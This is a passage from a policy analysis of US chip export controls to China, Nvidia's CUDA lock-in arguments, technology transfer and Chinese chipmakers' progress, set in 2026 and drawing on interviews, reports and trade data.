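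Europe has good engineers and a large market, the two things China's successes had in common. A common rule would also keep EU countries from undercutting one another to attract a battery factory, much as the railway ministry kept its train makers from bidding against each other. But Beijing can now review what Chinese companies take abroad, so Europe may face a single seller, while China had four. Terms that are too strict could also leave Europe with no factory to learn from.

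Xu (2026) reports in *Europe’s carmakers plan a comeback* that some European carmakers already plan to use Chinese technology to match Chinese prices by 2028, which would mean fewer jobs in Europe. They have reason to hurry, because Chinese brands had 14.6 percent of the European car market in September 2026, according to Stumpf in *America Is Getting Closer To Banning Chinese Cars Until At Least 2042*.

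*Why ‘reverse tech transfer’ from China won’t happen in the US* (Seth, 2026) describes how Canada has also sought Chinese investment and technology, while the United States has done the opposite. In early December, members of both parties and both houses of Congress agreed on a bill to ban Chinese vehicles (Select Committee on the CCP, *Moolenaar, Dingell Lead Bipartisan, Bicameral Agreement to Ban Chinese Vehicles*, 2026). The bill would block their import, sale and manufacture in the United States until at least 2042 and let the Commerce Department extend the ban five years at a time. The House planned to vote the following week.

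American policy is not entirely consistent. President Trump has invited Chinese carmakers to build cars in the United States, but his administration criticised Ford for its deals with Chinese companies, which include a joint venture with Geely announced in July and agreements with CATL and BYD (Paul Tan's Automotive News, *Ford blasted by Trump administration over deals with Chinese companies*, 2026). The bill's supporters cite spying and sabotage as well as competition. The risks of spying and sabotage could justify a ban even if there were much to learn from Chinese firms, but a ban would also deprive American carmakers of the kind of competitor that Tesla was for Chinese ones.

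### The case for American companies staying in China

Balbontin (2026) accuses China of forcing technology transfer and of planning to replace foreign firms with its own, yet still wants American companies to stay. In *US Technology Companies Should Keep Operating in China*, a report for the think tank ITIF, he concedes that some American investments trained engineers who now compete with American businesses. But he calls pushing American companies out "a self-inflicted wound", because Chinese companies would take over their sales.

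Balbontin's main evidence is official American data on companies in mainland China and Hong Kong with at least a 10 percent American stake. In 2023 these affiliates sold 70 percent of their output, worth $441 billion, inside China and about 10 percent in the United States. Balbontin would leave production for Chinese customers alone and encourage companies to move the rest elsewhere. He adds that companies with higher sales in China tend to spend more of their revenue on research, and that a presence there serves as a "listening post" for new technology and helps them recruit talent. The affiliates' own research spending in China more than doubled between 2014 and 2023, to nearly $7 billion.

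The $441 billion in revenue overstates what the United States would lose, because much of it pays for Chinese wages and parts. In a 2025 survey of American companies, 18 percent said their Chinese operations were unprofitable. The data also leave out contract manufacturing, including most of what Apple makes in China. The link with research spending could run the other way, since companies that invest heavily in research may have more to sell there.

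Balbontin's division between local sales and exports is also less helpful for judging technology transfer than it looks, because a factory that serves Chinese customers trains Chinese workers and suppliers just as an exporting one does. Tesla's Shanghai plant both sold cars in China and exported them. His case is stronger in industries where Chinese companies have already caught up. In the model by Choi and colleagues, a ban on new joint ventures from 2025 would make the United States slightly poorer.

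Balbontin also argues that Chinese companies and users who build on American technology come to depend on it. Supporters of chip sales to China rely heavily on the same argument.

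## Would selling AI chips keep China dependent?

Most AI developers train and run their models on chips designed by the American company Nvidia. They program these chips through CUDA, software that Nvidia built for its own hardware. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that Chinese companies will keep relying on American technology as long as they can buy it. His critics expect them to use Nvidia's chips until Chinese ones are good enough and then switch, as Chinese customers did with foreign cars and phones. The US government bars Nvidia from selling its best chips to China, so the debate is mostly about weaker chips, such as the H200 and the less powerful H20.

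### The case for sales

CUDA gives developers ready-made code and tools built up over nearly twenty years. In April 2026 Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in the episode *Jensen Huang*, that several hundred million Nvidia chips were in use and that every cloud service had them, so software written for CUDA could run almost anywhere. A developer who switches to another company's chips has to rewrite and retest part of that software, which may then run more slowly. Economists use the term lock-in when customers stay with a supplier because switching is expensive.

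Aaron Ginn's *Don't Surrender China's AI Market* (2025) compares an Nvidia chip to a games console. Buying a PlayStation doesn't make you Sony, he writes, because the value lies in the platform, and Chinese developers who write for Nvidia's platform strengthen it and weaken Huawei. Ginn runs Hydra Host, which manages AI data centres, and Nvidia promoted a later article of his on social media, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says H20 export controls didn't stop China's AI progress*.

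Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said in July 2025 that he wanted to sell China "enough that their developers get addicted to the American technology stack", while offering only Nvidia's "fourth best" chip (Rabello 2025, *Lutnick*). Three days later, the chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) wrote to remind Lutnick of his statement at his confirmation hearing that the United States must stop China from "using our tools to compete with us".

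Huang is also concerned about customers outside China. Chinese companies release many of their AI models for anyone to download. If engineers tune those models for Huawei's chips, a company in the Middle East or Southeast Asia that wants to use the models has a reason to buy the chips. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he did not want Huawei to have "a digital Belt and Road", a reference to China's programme of building infrastructure abroad (Gordon (2025), in *U.S.-China chip war*).

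The remaining arguments are about money. Culpium, a newsletter that opposes the sales, sets out the case for them in *Steelmanning Trump's Backflip on Nvidia Sales to China*. The argument is that the Chinese technology companies ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent will buy from Nvidia if they can, and Huawei will lose the orders that would have paid for its research and factories. A ban gives Huawei those customers even if its chips are worse. *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026) reports Huang's claim that Nvidia had about 95 percent of the Chinese market before the export controls. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* also argues that denying China chips pushes it to build up its own chip industry.

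Sales to China would also bring Nvidia more revenue for research, but this is a weaker argument for them than the effect on Huawei's revenue. Huang valued China's AI market at $50 billion in 2025, according to AsiaOne's *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). Patel put Nvidia's revenue at about $60 billion a quarter in April 2026, so winning that entire market would have added only around a fifth to its annual revenue. Huang also told Patel that Nvidia's chips were in short supply, and a company that can sell nearly everything it makes gains less from an extra customer. Sobolik, in *We Should Starve Adversaries’ AI Compute*, argues that the controls don't seem to be materially harming Nvidia.

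Some supporters also hope for political leverage, because Washington could threaten to cut China off from CUDA. Louis-Vincent Gave, who heads the financial firm Gavekal, compared the plan to a drug dealer's. But seeking this leverage weakens the commercial argument, because a customer who expects the seller's government to exploit its dependence has good reason to prepare an alternative.

### "We are not a car"

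Patel told Huang he was undecided about chip sales and would play devil's advocate. He pointed out that Tesla had sold excellent electric cars in China and Apple had sold excellent phones there, but neither had locked in its customers. Chinese companies now dominate both markets, and Patel asked why chips would be different.

Huang answered that switching computer chips is harder than switching car brands because software and developers tie customers to a type of computer, as with x86 and Arm processors. He also called it a "loser" attitude to assume that Nvidia would lose the Chinese market anyway.

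The record in other industries supports Patel. Culpium's author writes that in 25 years of covering the subject he has never seen a foreign company establish an unassailable position in China, in cars, medicine or technology. The Wall Street Journal's *Giving China Chips Derails Trump Decoupling*, a reply to Ginn, adds telecoms equipment, self-driving cars and cranes, all industries in which American companies accused Chinese firms of stealing technology and then selling it abroad below market prices. Huang draws the opposite lesson from telecoms. He says policies like the chip controls drove the American industry out of most of the world, though he did not tell Patel which policies he meant.

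Phones are a better test of Huang's argument than cars, because phone users also depend on software. Chinese brands took most of their home market from foreign phone makers, but their phones still ran on Google's Android. Huawei moved to its own operating system only after the US government cut it off from Google in 2019.

Huang's examples also support only part of his claim. Chinese customers stayed with x86 because their software needed it, but AMD's licence let them buy x86 processors from Hygon. Chinese phones kept using Arm's designs even while Arm could not remove the head of its Chinese affiliate. So customers can continue to depend on a technology without depending on the company that invented it. The equivalent for Nvidia would be a Chinese chip that runs CUDA programs. Just Security's *Selling AI Chips Won’t Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* reports that Huawei is investing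 in ways to make CUDA work with other chips.

Some supporters of export controls also reject the comparison with cars. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, Chris McGuire, a former White House official, says that China is very good at replacing foreign suppliers but will find advanced chips the hardest product to replace. His reason is that the best chips require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which China cannot buy. If he is right, Nvidia's lead in China depends more on the controls on chipmaking equipment than on its customers' reliance on CUDA.

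### What a buyer learns from a finished chip

Selling a chip gives away much less technical knowledge than most of the transfers in the earlier cases:

| What China gets | What its engineers can learn | What they still lack |
|---|---|---|
| A finished chip | Its speed, layout and packaging | The reasons for the design and the process for making it |
| A design licence, as at Hygon | How to adapt and maintain the design | Much of the reasoning behind it, and a factory |
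| A foreign-owned chip factory | How to run and repair a production line | Practice in developing a new process |
| A chipmaking machine | How to make chips with it, for years | How to build the machine |

Engineers can take a chip apart, photograph it layer by layer and measure its performance. Nvidia's H200 has about 80 billion transistors, the tiny switches that do the calculating, and photographs don't show why Nvidia's engineers arranged them as they did. A Chinese company could not simply copy the layout either, because Nvidia designed it for a TSMC manufacturing process that Chinese factories cannot match. The chip contains no record of the hundreds of steps and settings TSMC used.

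Engineers trying to copy a chip need only one to study, and a hundred thousand more would teach them almost nothing. Chinese companies have bought Nvidia chips for years, and smugglers have brought in restricted ones, so further sales would do little to help Huawei copy Nvidia.

Huawei could already design a good AI chip. McGuire says that in 2019 it designed one that was, on paper, the most powerful in the world, and TSMC made it. After the US government cut Huawei off from TSMC, the company lost access to a good factory. It made no AI chips until 2024, and by his account the one it then produced was substantially worse. TBPN Digest's *Nvidia H20 export debate* (2025), a summary of an interview with Ginn, reports that he likewise sees the real exposure of intellectual property in chipmaking equipment and design software.

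But Nvidia's chips can also help engineers design and make other chips. Culpium points to cuLitho, Nvidia's software for the heavy calculations that lithography requires. A Chinese chipmaker could use cuLitho to improve the chips meant to replace Nvidia's.

Technical support could pass on know-how too. Huang told Patel that Nvidia assigns a huge number of engineers to AI companies and often makes their models run two or three times as fast. If Nvidia gave Chinese customers the same help, it would train them much as Apple trained its suppliers, and they could apply some of what they learned to Huawei's chips.

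### What it costs to leave CUDA

Most AI developers use a framework such as PyTorch, which supports chips from several companies, rather than writing for CUDA directly. The framework relies on kernels, small programs that carry out the heaviest calculations on one type of chip. A company that changes chips has to replace its kernels, check that its models still give the right results, and get thousands of the new chips to work together.

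Some of the best American AI companies have moved away from Nvidia's chips. Just Security reports that Anthropic started on them but moved most of its work to Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs. Google trains its Gemini models on TPUs. Just Security argues that if American companies could leave Nvidia without political pressure, Chinese companies under orders to leave probably can too.

Huang called Anthropic "a unique instance, not a trend". He said it had chosen other chips because Google and Amazon made large early investments in it, which Nvidia could not do at the time. He noted that OpenAI still relies overwhelmingly on Nvidia. He acknowledged that models can run on other chips but said that moving them takes a lot of work and doesn't make them run better.

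Switching to another chip supplier costs large customers less relative to what they spend on chips, because much of the work is the same whether a company has a thousand chips or a million. If switching takes $100 million worth of engineers' time, that is 2 percent of chip spending for a company that spends $5 billion, but ten times the chip spending of a start-up that spends $10 million. The customers who buy the most are therefore the least locked in. Patel noted that five large cloud companies provide 60 percent of Nvidia's revenue. Huang replied that they rent most of those chips to outside customers, who want Nvidia. Alibaba's cloud customers in China could want Nvidia too.

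The cost should also fall as AI models get better at programming. As Patel pointed out, writing kernels is a good task for AI because a computer can automatically check whether a new kernel is correct and how fast it runs. Nvidia also uses AI to write kernels, so its own software will improve too.

The American examples are weaker evidence about whether Chinese companies would want to leave Nvidia. Anthropic and Google moved to powerful chips available in large numbers, whereas a Chinese company would usually have to accept slower chips in short supply. Still, DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI developers, optimised its V4 model for Huawei's Ascend chips, according to Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026). Huang had told Patel that it would be "a horrible outcome for our nation" if DeepSeek came out on Huawei first.

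If lock-in is strong, a ban would hurt Nvidia more in the long run, because Chinese developers who had built on Huawei's software would be reluctant to return. If lock-in is weak, Nvidia could win them back later with a better chip, but selling to them now would not keep them either. Huang's case for selling therefore depends on strong lock-in among the large Chinese companies that buy most of the chips, but the American evidence suggests that lock-in is weakest among large buyers.

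### Would Beijing allow the dependence?

Even a Chinese company that wants to stay with Nvidia needs its government's permission. Chinese officials told companies not to buy the H20 after Washington allowed its sale again in 2025, and they later restricted purchases of the H200. Lutnick's use of the word "addicted" added to the opposition in a country where foreign merchants once sold opium. OODA Loop's *China Tells Tech Giants to Halt Nvidia H20 Orders*, citing the Financial Times, says some senior Chinese leaders found his remarks insulting.

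Brookings argues in *Ball game's over* that Beijing no longer considers American chip companies reliable suppliers, which was probably a bigger reason than the insult. Nvidia had designed the H20 to comply with US rules, but Washington banned it in April 2025, then reversed itself in July. A Chinese company that built its business on the H200 would have to worry about another ban.

Beijing has accepted worse products before to build up a domestic supplier. In the early 2000s it refused to let Visa and Mastercard handle payments within China, although their networks were better than that of the local company, UnionPay. China lost a WTO case over this in 2012 and agreed to open the market, but Mastercard did not process its first domestic payment until 2024, and Visa was still waiting for a licence in June 2026. By then UnionPay was as good as its foreign competitors. China protected its battery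 makers from Korean competition in much the same way.

Huang is probably right that Chinese companies want his chips. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent compete with Huawei in cloud computing and other businesses, so they would rather not depend on it for chips. But they have not been able to act freely on that preference.

*U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (Bresnick, 2026) describes China's strategy as keeping what access it can to the best American chips while building up its own industry. Officials told data centres to buy more than half of their chips from Chinese producers and AI companies to run their finished models on Chinese chips, but they also considered allowing the H200 for advanced research.

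This strategy weakens the argument that an American ban would give Huawei a captive market, because Beijing can create one without a ban. Suppose Chinese companies want three million AI chips a year and Chinese factories can make one million. The government can require companies to buy that million and let them import the other two million from Nvidia. Huawei and its Chinese competitors then sell as many chips as they would have sold under a ban. If they can make 1.5 million the next year, the government raises the quota. McGuire makes the same point, and his interviewer, Jordan Schneider, adds that Chinese suppliers have gradually taken over other markets in this way as their capacity grew.

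A ban would still help Huawei somewhat. The company could charge higher prices if buyers had no alternative, and developers would have to spend their time improving its software instead of Nvidia's.

It is harder to say how much the American controls added to Beijing's determination to make its own chips. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks they added little. "They are determined to develop their native chip industry one way or another," he wrote in a January 2026 post quoted by AsiaOne. China had spent heavily on its chip industry long before the controls. But its private companies had mostly kept buying from Nvidia, so the controls probably changed their behaviour more than the government's.

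Renting out computing power would give the United States more control than selling chips. Just Security compares a chip to a generator, which its owner can run without the manufacturer, and a cloud service to a power company, which can cut off the supply. Washington could stop Nvidia from delivering updates and replacements, but it could not easily turn off chips already in a Chinese data centre. Nvidia insists its chips have no "kill switches". But Beijing would presumably dislike depending on a foreign cloud service even more than on foreign chips, and Washington has moved to restrict Chinese companies' access to American chips abroad.

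### Computing power and its military uses

In most of the earlier cases, the foreign company's loss was commercial and took years to appear. Kawasaki had time to earn money from its trains before its former partner became a competitor. A buyer learns little from an AI chip but can use it to train or run AI models as soon as it is installed. Those models may have military uses, and the harm would then fall on the United States and its allies, even if Nvidia never lost a sale.

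At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of "boosting the profits of his company by putting America's national security at risk" (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang does not want to sell China everything, and says in his written testimony that America should get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). He and his critics disagree about how much China could do with the chips he would sell it.

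McGuire lists three military uses: planning and logistics, cyberattacks, and drones that work together without a human controller. Large numbers of these drones would need a good model, and a lot of computing power while they operated. He also argues that civilian sales help the military indirectly, because when Chinese companies can buy Nvidia's chips, more Chinese chips are left for the armed forces.

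Procurement documents provide some direct evidence that the Chinese military wants American-designed chips. Bresnick describes a Georgetown University study of thousands of these documents, in which the military asked for AI to identify targets, coordinate drone swarms and support commanders' decisions. It often requested American-designed chips, including some under export controls. DeepSeek's models, which the company trained on American chips, also appear repeatedly. The documents don't always show what the military received, and Bresnick found no sign that American companies supplied the military directly. He adds that some military applications, particularly image recognition, don't necessarily need advanced chips.

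Patel pressed Huang hardest on cyberattacks. Anthropic had just announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic withheld the model from the public so that companies could first repair their software. Patel argued that American companies had time to prepare because they had more computing power and built such a model first. More chips would also let an attacker run a million copies of such a model instead of a thousand.

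Huang said China already had enough computing power for the attacks Patel feared. By his account, Anthropic trained Mythos on a fairly ordinary amount of computing power, and China has plenty of chips, excellent researchers and enough electricity to make up for weaker chips by using more of them. He argued that Patel's reasoning could also justify banning the sale of ordinary memory chips or electricity. He thought the United States should instead talk to China about which uses of AI both countries would rule out.

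*China does not need Nvidia chips in the AI war* (Kumar, 2025) also rejects the military argument for controls. Brookings cites the analyst Paul Triolo, who says that the Chinese military and AI companies can now meet their needs with domestic chips. This is plausible for the military's most urgent needs, because Beijing could give it first choice of Chinese-made chips. A ban would then mainly limit Chinese AI companies, and would affect the armed forces later, through weaker models and less spare capacity.

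Huang's point about electricity is a poor argument for selling chips to China. If China has powered data centres standing empty, as he told Patel, then it lacks chips and could use any it bought immediately. Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic told the Senate that China meaningfully lagged in computing power but not in energy or talent (Chhabra, 2025). Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies, so he has an interest in this dispute, as do Amodei and Huang. But Huang also told Patel that Chinese companies want Nvidia's chips because they are better, so those companies would gain something from buying them even if they already had many other chips.

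Amodei compared the chip sales to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). Huang called such comparisons "lunacy". A chip has far more peaceful uses than a bomb, and most Chinese buyers would use it for ordinary business. The comparison fits a model like Mythos better, since it can find security weaknesses for attackers to exploit, although defenders can also use it to repair them.

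How much the immediate gain in computing power matters depends largely on timing. Supporters of controls expect them to delay China, not to stop it forever. The Wall Street Journal's *Scrapping AI Export Controls Is Self-Defeating* (2025) calls them a "speed bump", and Patel spoke of "a few critical years" in which AI models would become capable of serious attacks. If those years are decisive, a delay is very valuable, even if it makes Huawei stronger later. Huang asked which years Patel meant, and worried more about whose chips the world would use afterwards. *Ball game's over* suggests that being a few months behind in AI models may not matter much, because a country gains most by using AI widely across its economy. That may be true of business software, but a few months matter a great deal to a company trying to repair its systems before an attacker finds the flaws.

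## What happened to Chinese chips under export controls

The US government has restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to all of China since October 2022, long enough to check some predictions. Chinese companies have taken over most of their home market for AI chips, as critics of the controls expected. But they make too few chips, and those chips are far less powerful than Nvidia's best, as supporters expected. The two sides disagree about how much the controls caused either result.

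### From the 2022 rules to the H200

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| April 2018 | The US bars chip sales to ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company |
| July 2019 | The Netherlands, under American pressure, cancels a licence to sell an EUV machine to SMIC |
| October 2022 | The US restricts advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment for all of China |
| April and July 2025 | The US bans Nvidia's H20, then allows it again |
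| January 2026 | The US starts to consider licences for the H200 |
| August 2026 | China lets in the first H200s |
| November 2026 | The US requires licences for overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies |

The 2022 rules barred Nvidia and AMD from selling their most powerful AI chips to China, and barred American companies and citizens from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips. Washington then persuaded Japan and the Netherlands to tighten their own rules on chipmaking equipment. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, which criticizes the policy, traces it to a speech that autumn in which Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, linked computing power to national security.

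Nvidia kept designing chips that fell just below the limits, including the H20. The H200 has more than six times the H20's processing power, by the measure the US rules use. Under the January 2026 arrangement, the chips passed through the United States so that the government could collect a 25 percent tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

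China was slow to let in Nvidia's H200 chips. By July, Washington had licensed more buyers, but deliveries were still negligible (Li 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). ByteDance and Tencent received the first H200s in August, under import licences that Beijing granted case by case. Each buyer's American licence covered up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland (James 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that this meant Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them.

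At the end of August, Nvidia still expected no data-centre revenue from China (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*). In the quarter to 25 October it sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips there, or 2 percent of its announced revenue of $115.8 billion. That would be about 80,000 chips at an assumed price of $30,000 each. On 17 November the company said it was no longer shipping the chips and had left them out of its forecast (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*).

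Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November after leaks about an affair with an executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying Chinese customers with American computing power. The board reinstated him on 23 November, according to Xinhua's *NVIDIA board reinstates Jensen Huang as president, CEO and board director* (2026). The Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its Entity List the same day.

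### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Chinese companies could use chips without importing them by renting computing power from data centres abroad. In October the Russian site ServerNews (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, put this rented capacity at the equivalent of 1 million Nvidia H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The H100, from 2022, has the same processing power as the H200 but less memory. Chinese companies were therefore renting perhaps ten times as much computing power as Nvidia sold them in its one good quarter.

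The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, targets this route. The bureau, part of the Commerce Department, runs export controls, but according to the official announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

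A company now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere abroad if it knows the centre will supply a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold, a small number for a company training a leading AI model.

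The rule exempts commercial systems that recommend products or videos. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Exporters also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company. The rule also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to have their chips made in foreign factories.

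China's foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion", and its commerce ministry warned of countermeasures, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026).

Suppliers reacted quickly. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis dated 4 December, cites reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Data centres there with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their chips. The article also describes a remaining gap, since Chinese companies may still legally build data centres inside the United States and use them from abroad.

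Smuggling is another gap in the controls. Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China, roughly equivalent to a million H100s. Their public evidence is that China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports exporting to China. China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records its next stop, so a server that travels through Malaysia appears only in the Chinese figure. Servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 on average, far more than ordinary servers.

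This is good evidence that many AI servers reached China through other countries. The total is less certain, because it also relies on private sources and on data that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers.

### What Chinese chipmakers can supply

Estimates of Huawei's output differ widely. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who ran the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. That September, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading Ascend 910C chips in 2026, roughly double the 2025 number, which implies about 300,000 in 2025, well above Kessler's maximum. Both estimates are now old, and the 2026 figure is planned rather than actual output.

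At its September 2026 conference, Huawei brought forward the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by nine months, but admitted that it could not meet demand (Peddie 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*).

Part of the shortage comes from manufacturing. Without EUV machines, Chinese factories have to print the finest patterns in several passes on older machines. Each extra pass takes time and can introduce a fault, so a factory gets fewer working chips from the same equipment.

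Memory is the other bottleneck. An AI chip spends much of its time waiting for data, so it needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Downing (2026) reports in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese company makes HBM in volume yet. Huawei sells chips with own-brand HBM but has not named the manufacturer. In early December it asked prospective buyers of the Ascend 960DT to find their own HBM, according to Peddie (2026) in *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM*.

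Huawei's researchers plan to present a custom memory design in February 2027. It would move 4,096 bits at a time, twice as many as HBM4, the standard they compare it with. Even if their conference paper shows that the design works, it will not show whether a factory can mass-produce the memory cheaply.

David Feith, a former US official who is now at the Hudson Institute and supports the controls, says Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best. The gap could reach 17 times by 2027, based on the companies' published plans. He says Huawei's Ascend 950PR, which had been on sale for three months when he wrote, was still behind Nvidia's H100 from 2022. Huawei makes up for some of this by connecting very large numbers of chips, but this uses more electricity and more chips, which Huawei is short of.

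Chinese companies nevertheless dominate sales at home. Deng (2026) reports in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* that by June 2026 analysts expected Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer, to lead the AI server market. Tom's Hardware published a forecast under the title *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. Huang says Nvidia alone had about 95 percent of the market before the controls.

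Chinese chips could make up 90 percent of domestic sales while Chinese companies still depend heavily on American chips. Suppose Chinese companies buy 900,000 Chinese chips and 100,000 H200s, and rent the equivalent of another million H100s abroad. If each Chinese chip is half as powerful as an H100, Chinese chips provide only 29 percent of the computing power these companies use. Smuggled chips would lower that share further.

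These shortages raise costs for Chinese AI developers. AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, tentatively estimates that computing power costs them about 60 percent more than it would without the controls. It also cites reports that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025. Together, these figures imply that American companies got about 6.4 times as much computing power. Without the extra cost, the ratio would be 4, so most of the gap comes from the difference in spending. But the controls may also have reduced Chinese spending by limiting the chips that companies could buy.

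The chip gap has not produced an equal gap in AI models. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) still rated the G7 countries and their partners as dominant in semiconductors, but at parity with China in AI models.

### Did the controls speed up replacement?

*US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* (Hale, 2026) describes a report that found Chinese companies had benefited from the controls. The Cipher Brief, an American security news site, also argues that the controls promoted self-reliance, but acknowledges that they "undoubtedly bought time".

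Export controls could plausibly help Chinese toolmakers by bringing them customers. A factory that can buy a proven American machine has little reason to try a Chinese one, and a Chinese supplier without customers cannot learn what goes wrong with its machines in production. Even the fear of a ban can give factories a reason to switch. In 2019, the Chinese memory maker YMTC and its suppliers had more than 800 people working full time to remove American technology from its factories, although no significant US controls applied to YMTC at the time.

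That example comes from Gregory Allen, who nevertheless rejects the simple claim that controls speed up replacement. In CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, with data to 2024, he argues that China had decided to replace foreign chips and equipment long before. A 2006 science plan called for self-sufficiency in semiconductors. In 2014 China announced a national chip plan with a state fund that Contrary Research, the research arm of an investment firm, puts at $26.1 billion. A government roadmap of 2015 then set detailed targets for equipment:

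| Target set in 2015 | Deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese suppliers provide half of the equipment for 90 to 32-nanometre chips | Before 2020 | They had 10 to 15 percent of all equipment sales in China in 2023 |
| China makes immersion lithography machines | Before 2025 | Production had reportedly begun by July 2026, but the machines needed more testing |
| China makes EUV lithography machines | Before 2030 | A reported prototype had not made a working chip by December 2025 |

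These targets show that China's ambition predates the controls. They are less useful for measuring how fast China progressed, because officials may have set them too high. China could have missed a target whether the controls sped up its progress a little, slowed it a little or had no effect. The EUV project may come close to its deadline, even though the EUV machine is the one China has been denied longest.

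Research spending is a better test of whether the controls started the boom. If they did, it should have taken off after 2018. Allen collected figures for China's eight largest listed equipment makers and found that their research spending grew very fast from 2015 on, both before and after the first controls, with somewhat slower percentage growth after 2021. The figures leave out Shanghai Microelectronics, a lithography company, and Huawei's equipment subsidiaries. Leaving out Huawei is a serious omission because it had more reason than almost any other company to respond to the controls.

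Allen also compares chipmaking with other industries. China came to dominate solar cells, and the machines for making them, without any American export controls. Chinese electric carmakers advanced quickly while Tesla was training their suppliers. Foreign sales can therefore help Chinese competitors too. But solar equipment is much simpler than chipmaking equipment, as Allen acknowledges, so the comparison does not show what unrestricted sales of chipmaking machines would have done.

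Comparing different kinds of chipmaking equipment has a similar problem, because governments restrict the machines that are hardest to copy, and China would probably have made the least progress on those anyway. A fairer test would measure how fast the Chinese share of sales grew for each type of machine before and after it was restricted, then compare the change with that for machines that stayed legal. Faster growth among the newly restricted types would support the critics. The test would also need to check whether the Chinese machines performed as well as foreign ones, since a factory that has no alternative will buy a worse machine.

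The foreign companies' accounts also complicate the critics' case, because the three largest American equipment makers' sales grew faster in China than in the rest of the world every year from 2016 to 2024 (the 2024 figure is an estimate). Chinese factories were stockpiling foreign machines before the next round of restrictions, so for several years the threat of controls led them to buy more foreign equipment as well as look for Chinese alternatives.

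Allen offers an explanation that fits both sides. The controls of 2018 to 2020 frightened Chinese companies into wanting to replace American technology, but mostly left them free to buy American parts and hire American experts. The rules of 2022 and 2023 took away much of that help. If he is right, the early controls probably sped up replacement and the later ones made it harder. He says the data fit this account but do not prove it.

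Chris McGuire puts more weight on Huawei's loss of access to TSMC, after which Huawei made no AI chips until 2024. This is strong evidence that the restrictions set back China's most capable chip designer by years, even if they also made it more determined.

Washington eased controls on the H20 and H200, but China did not return to buying freely, so the easing did not restore its old dependence. This cannot show whether Beijing would have been as determined to reduce that dependence if the controls had never existed, because Washington had already banned chips several times by 2025.

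### Why a chip ban and an equipment ban work differently

A ban on any product helps the Chinese companies that make a substitute and hurts those that need the product. The same company can be on different sides of two bans:

| What the US restricts | Who gains customers in China | Who loses something they need |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Huawei, Cambricon | AI developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek |
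| High-bandwidth memory | Memory makers such as CXMT | Huawei, Cambricon |
| Chipmaking machines | Equipment makers such as Naura | Chip factories, and so Huawei |
| Parts for those machines | Chinese parts makers | Naura and its competitors |

A chip ban gives Huawei more orders, and an equipment ban limits how many of them it can fill. A government that restricts chips but allows sales of chipmaking equipment therefore increases demand for Huawei's chips and helps it meet that demand. Restricting equipment while allowing chip sales limits Huawei's output and exposes it to foreign competition, but the imported chips immediately give Chinese AI developers more computing power.

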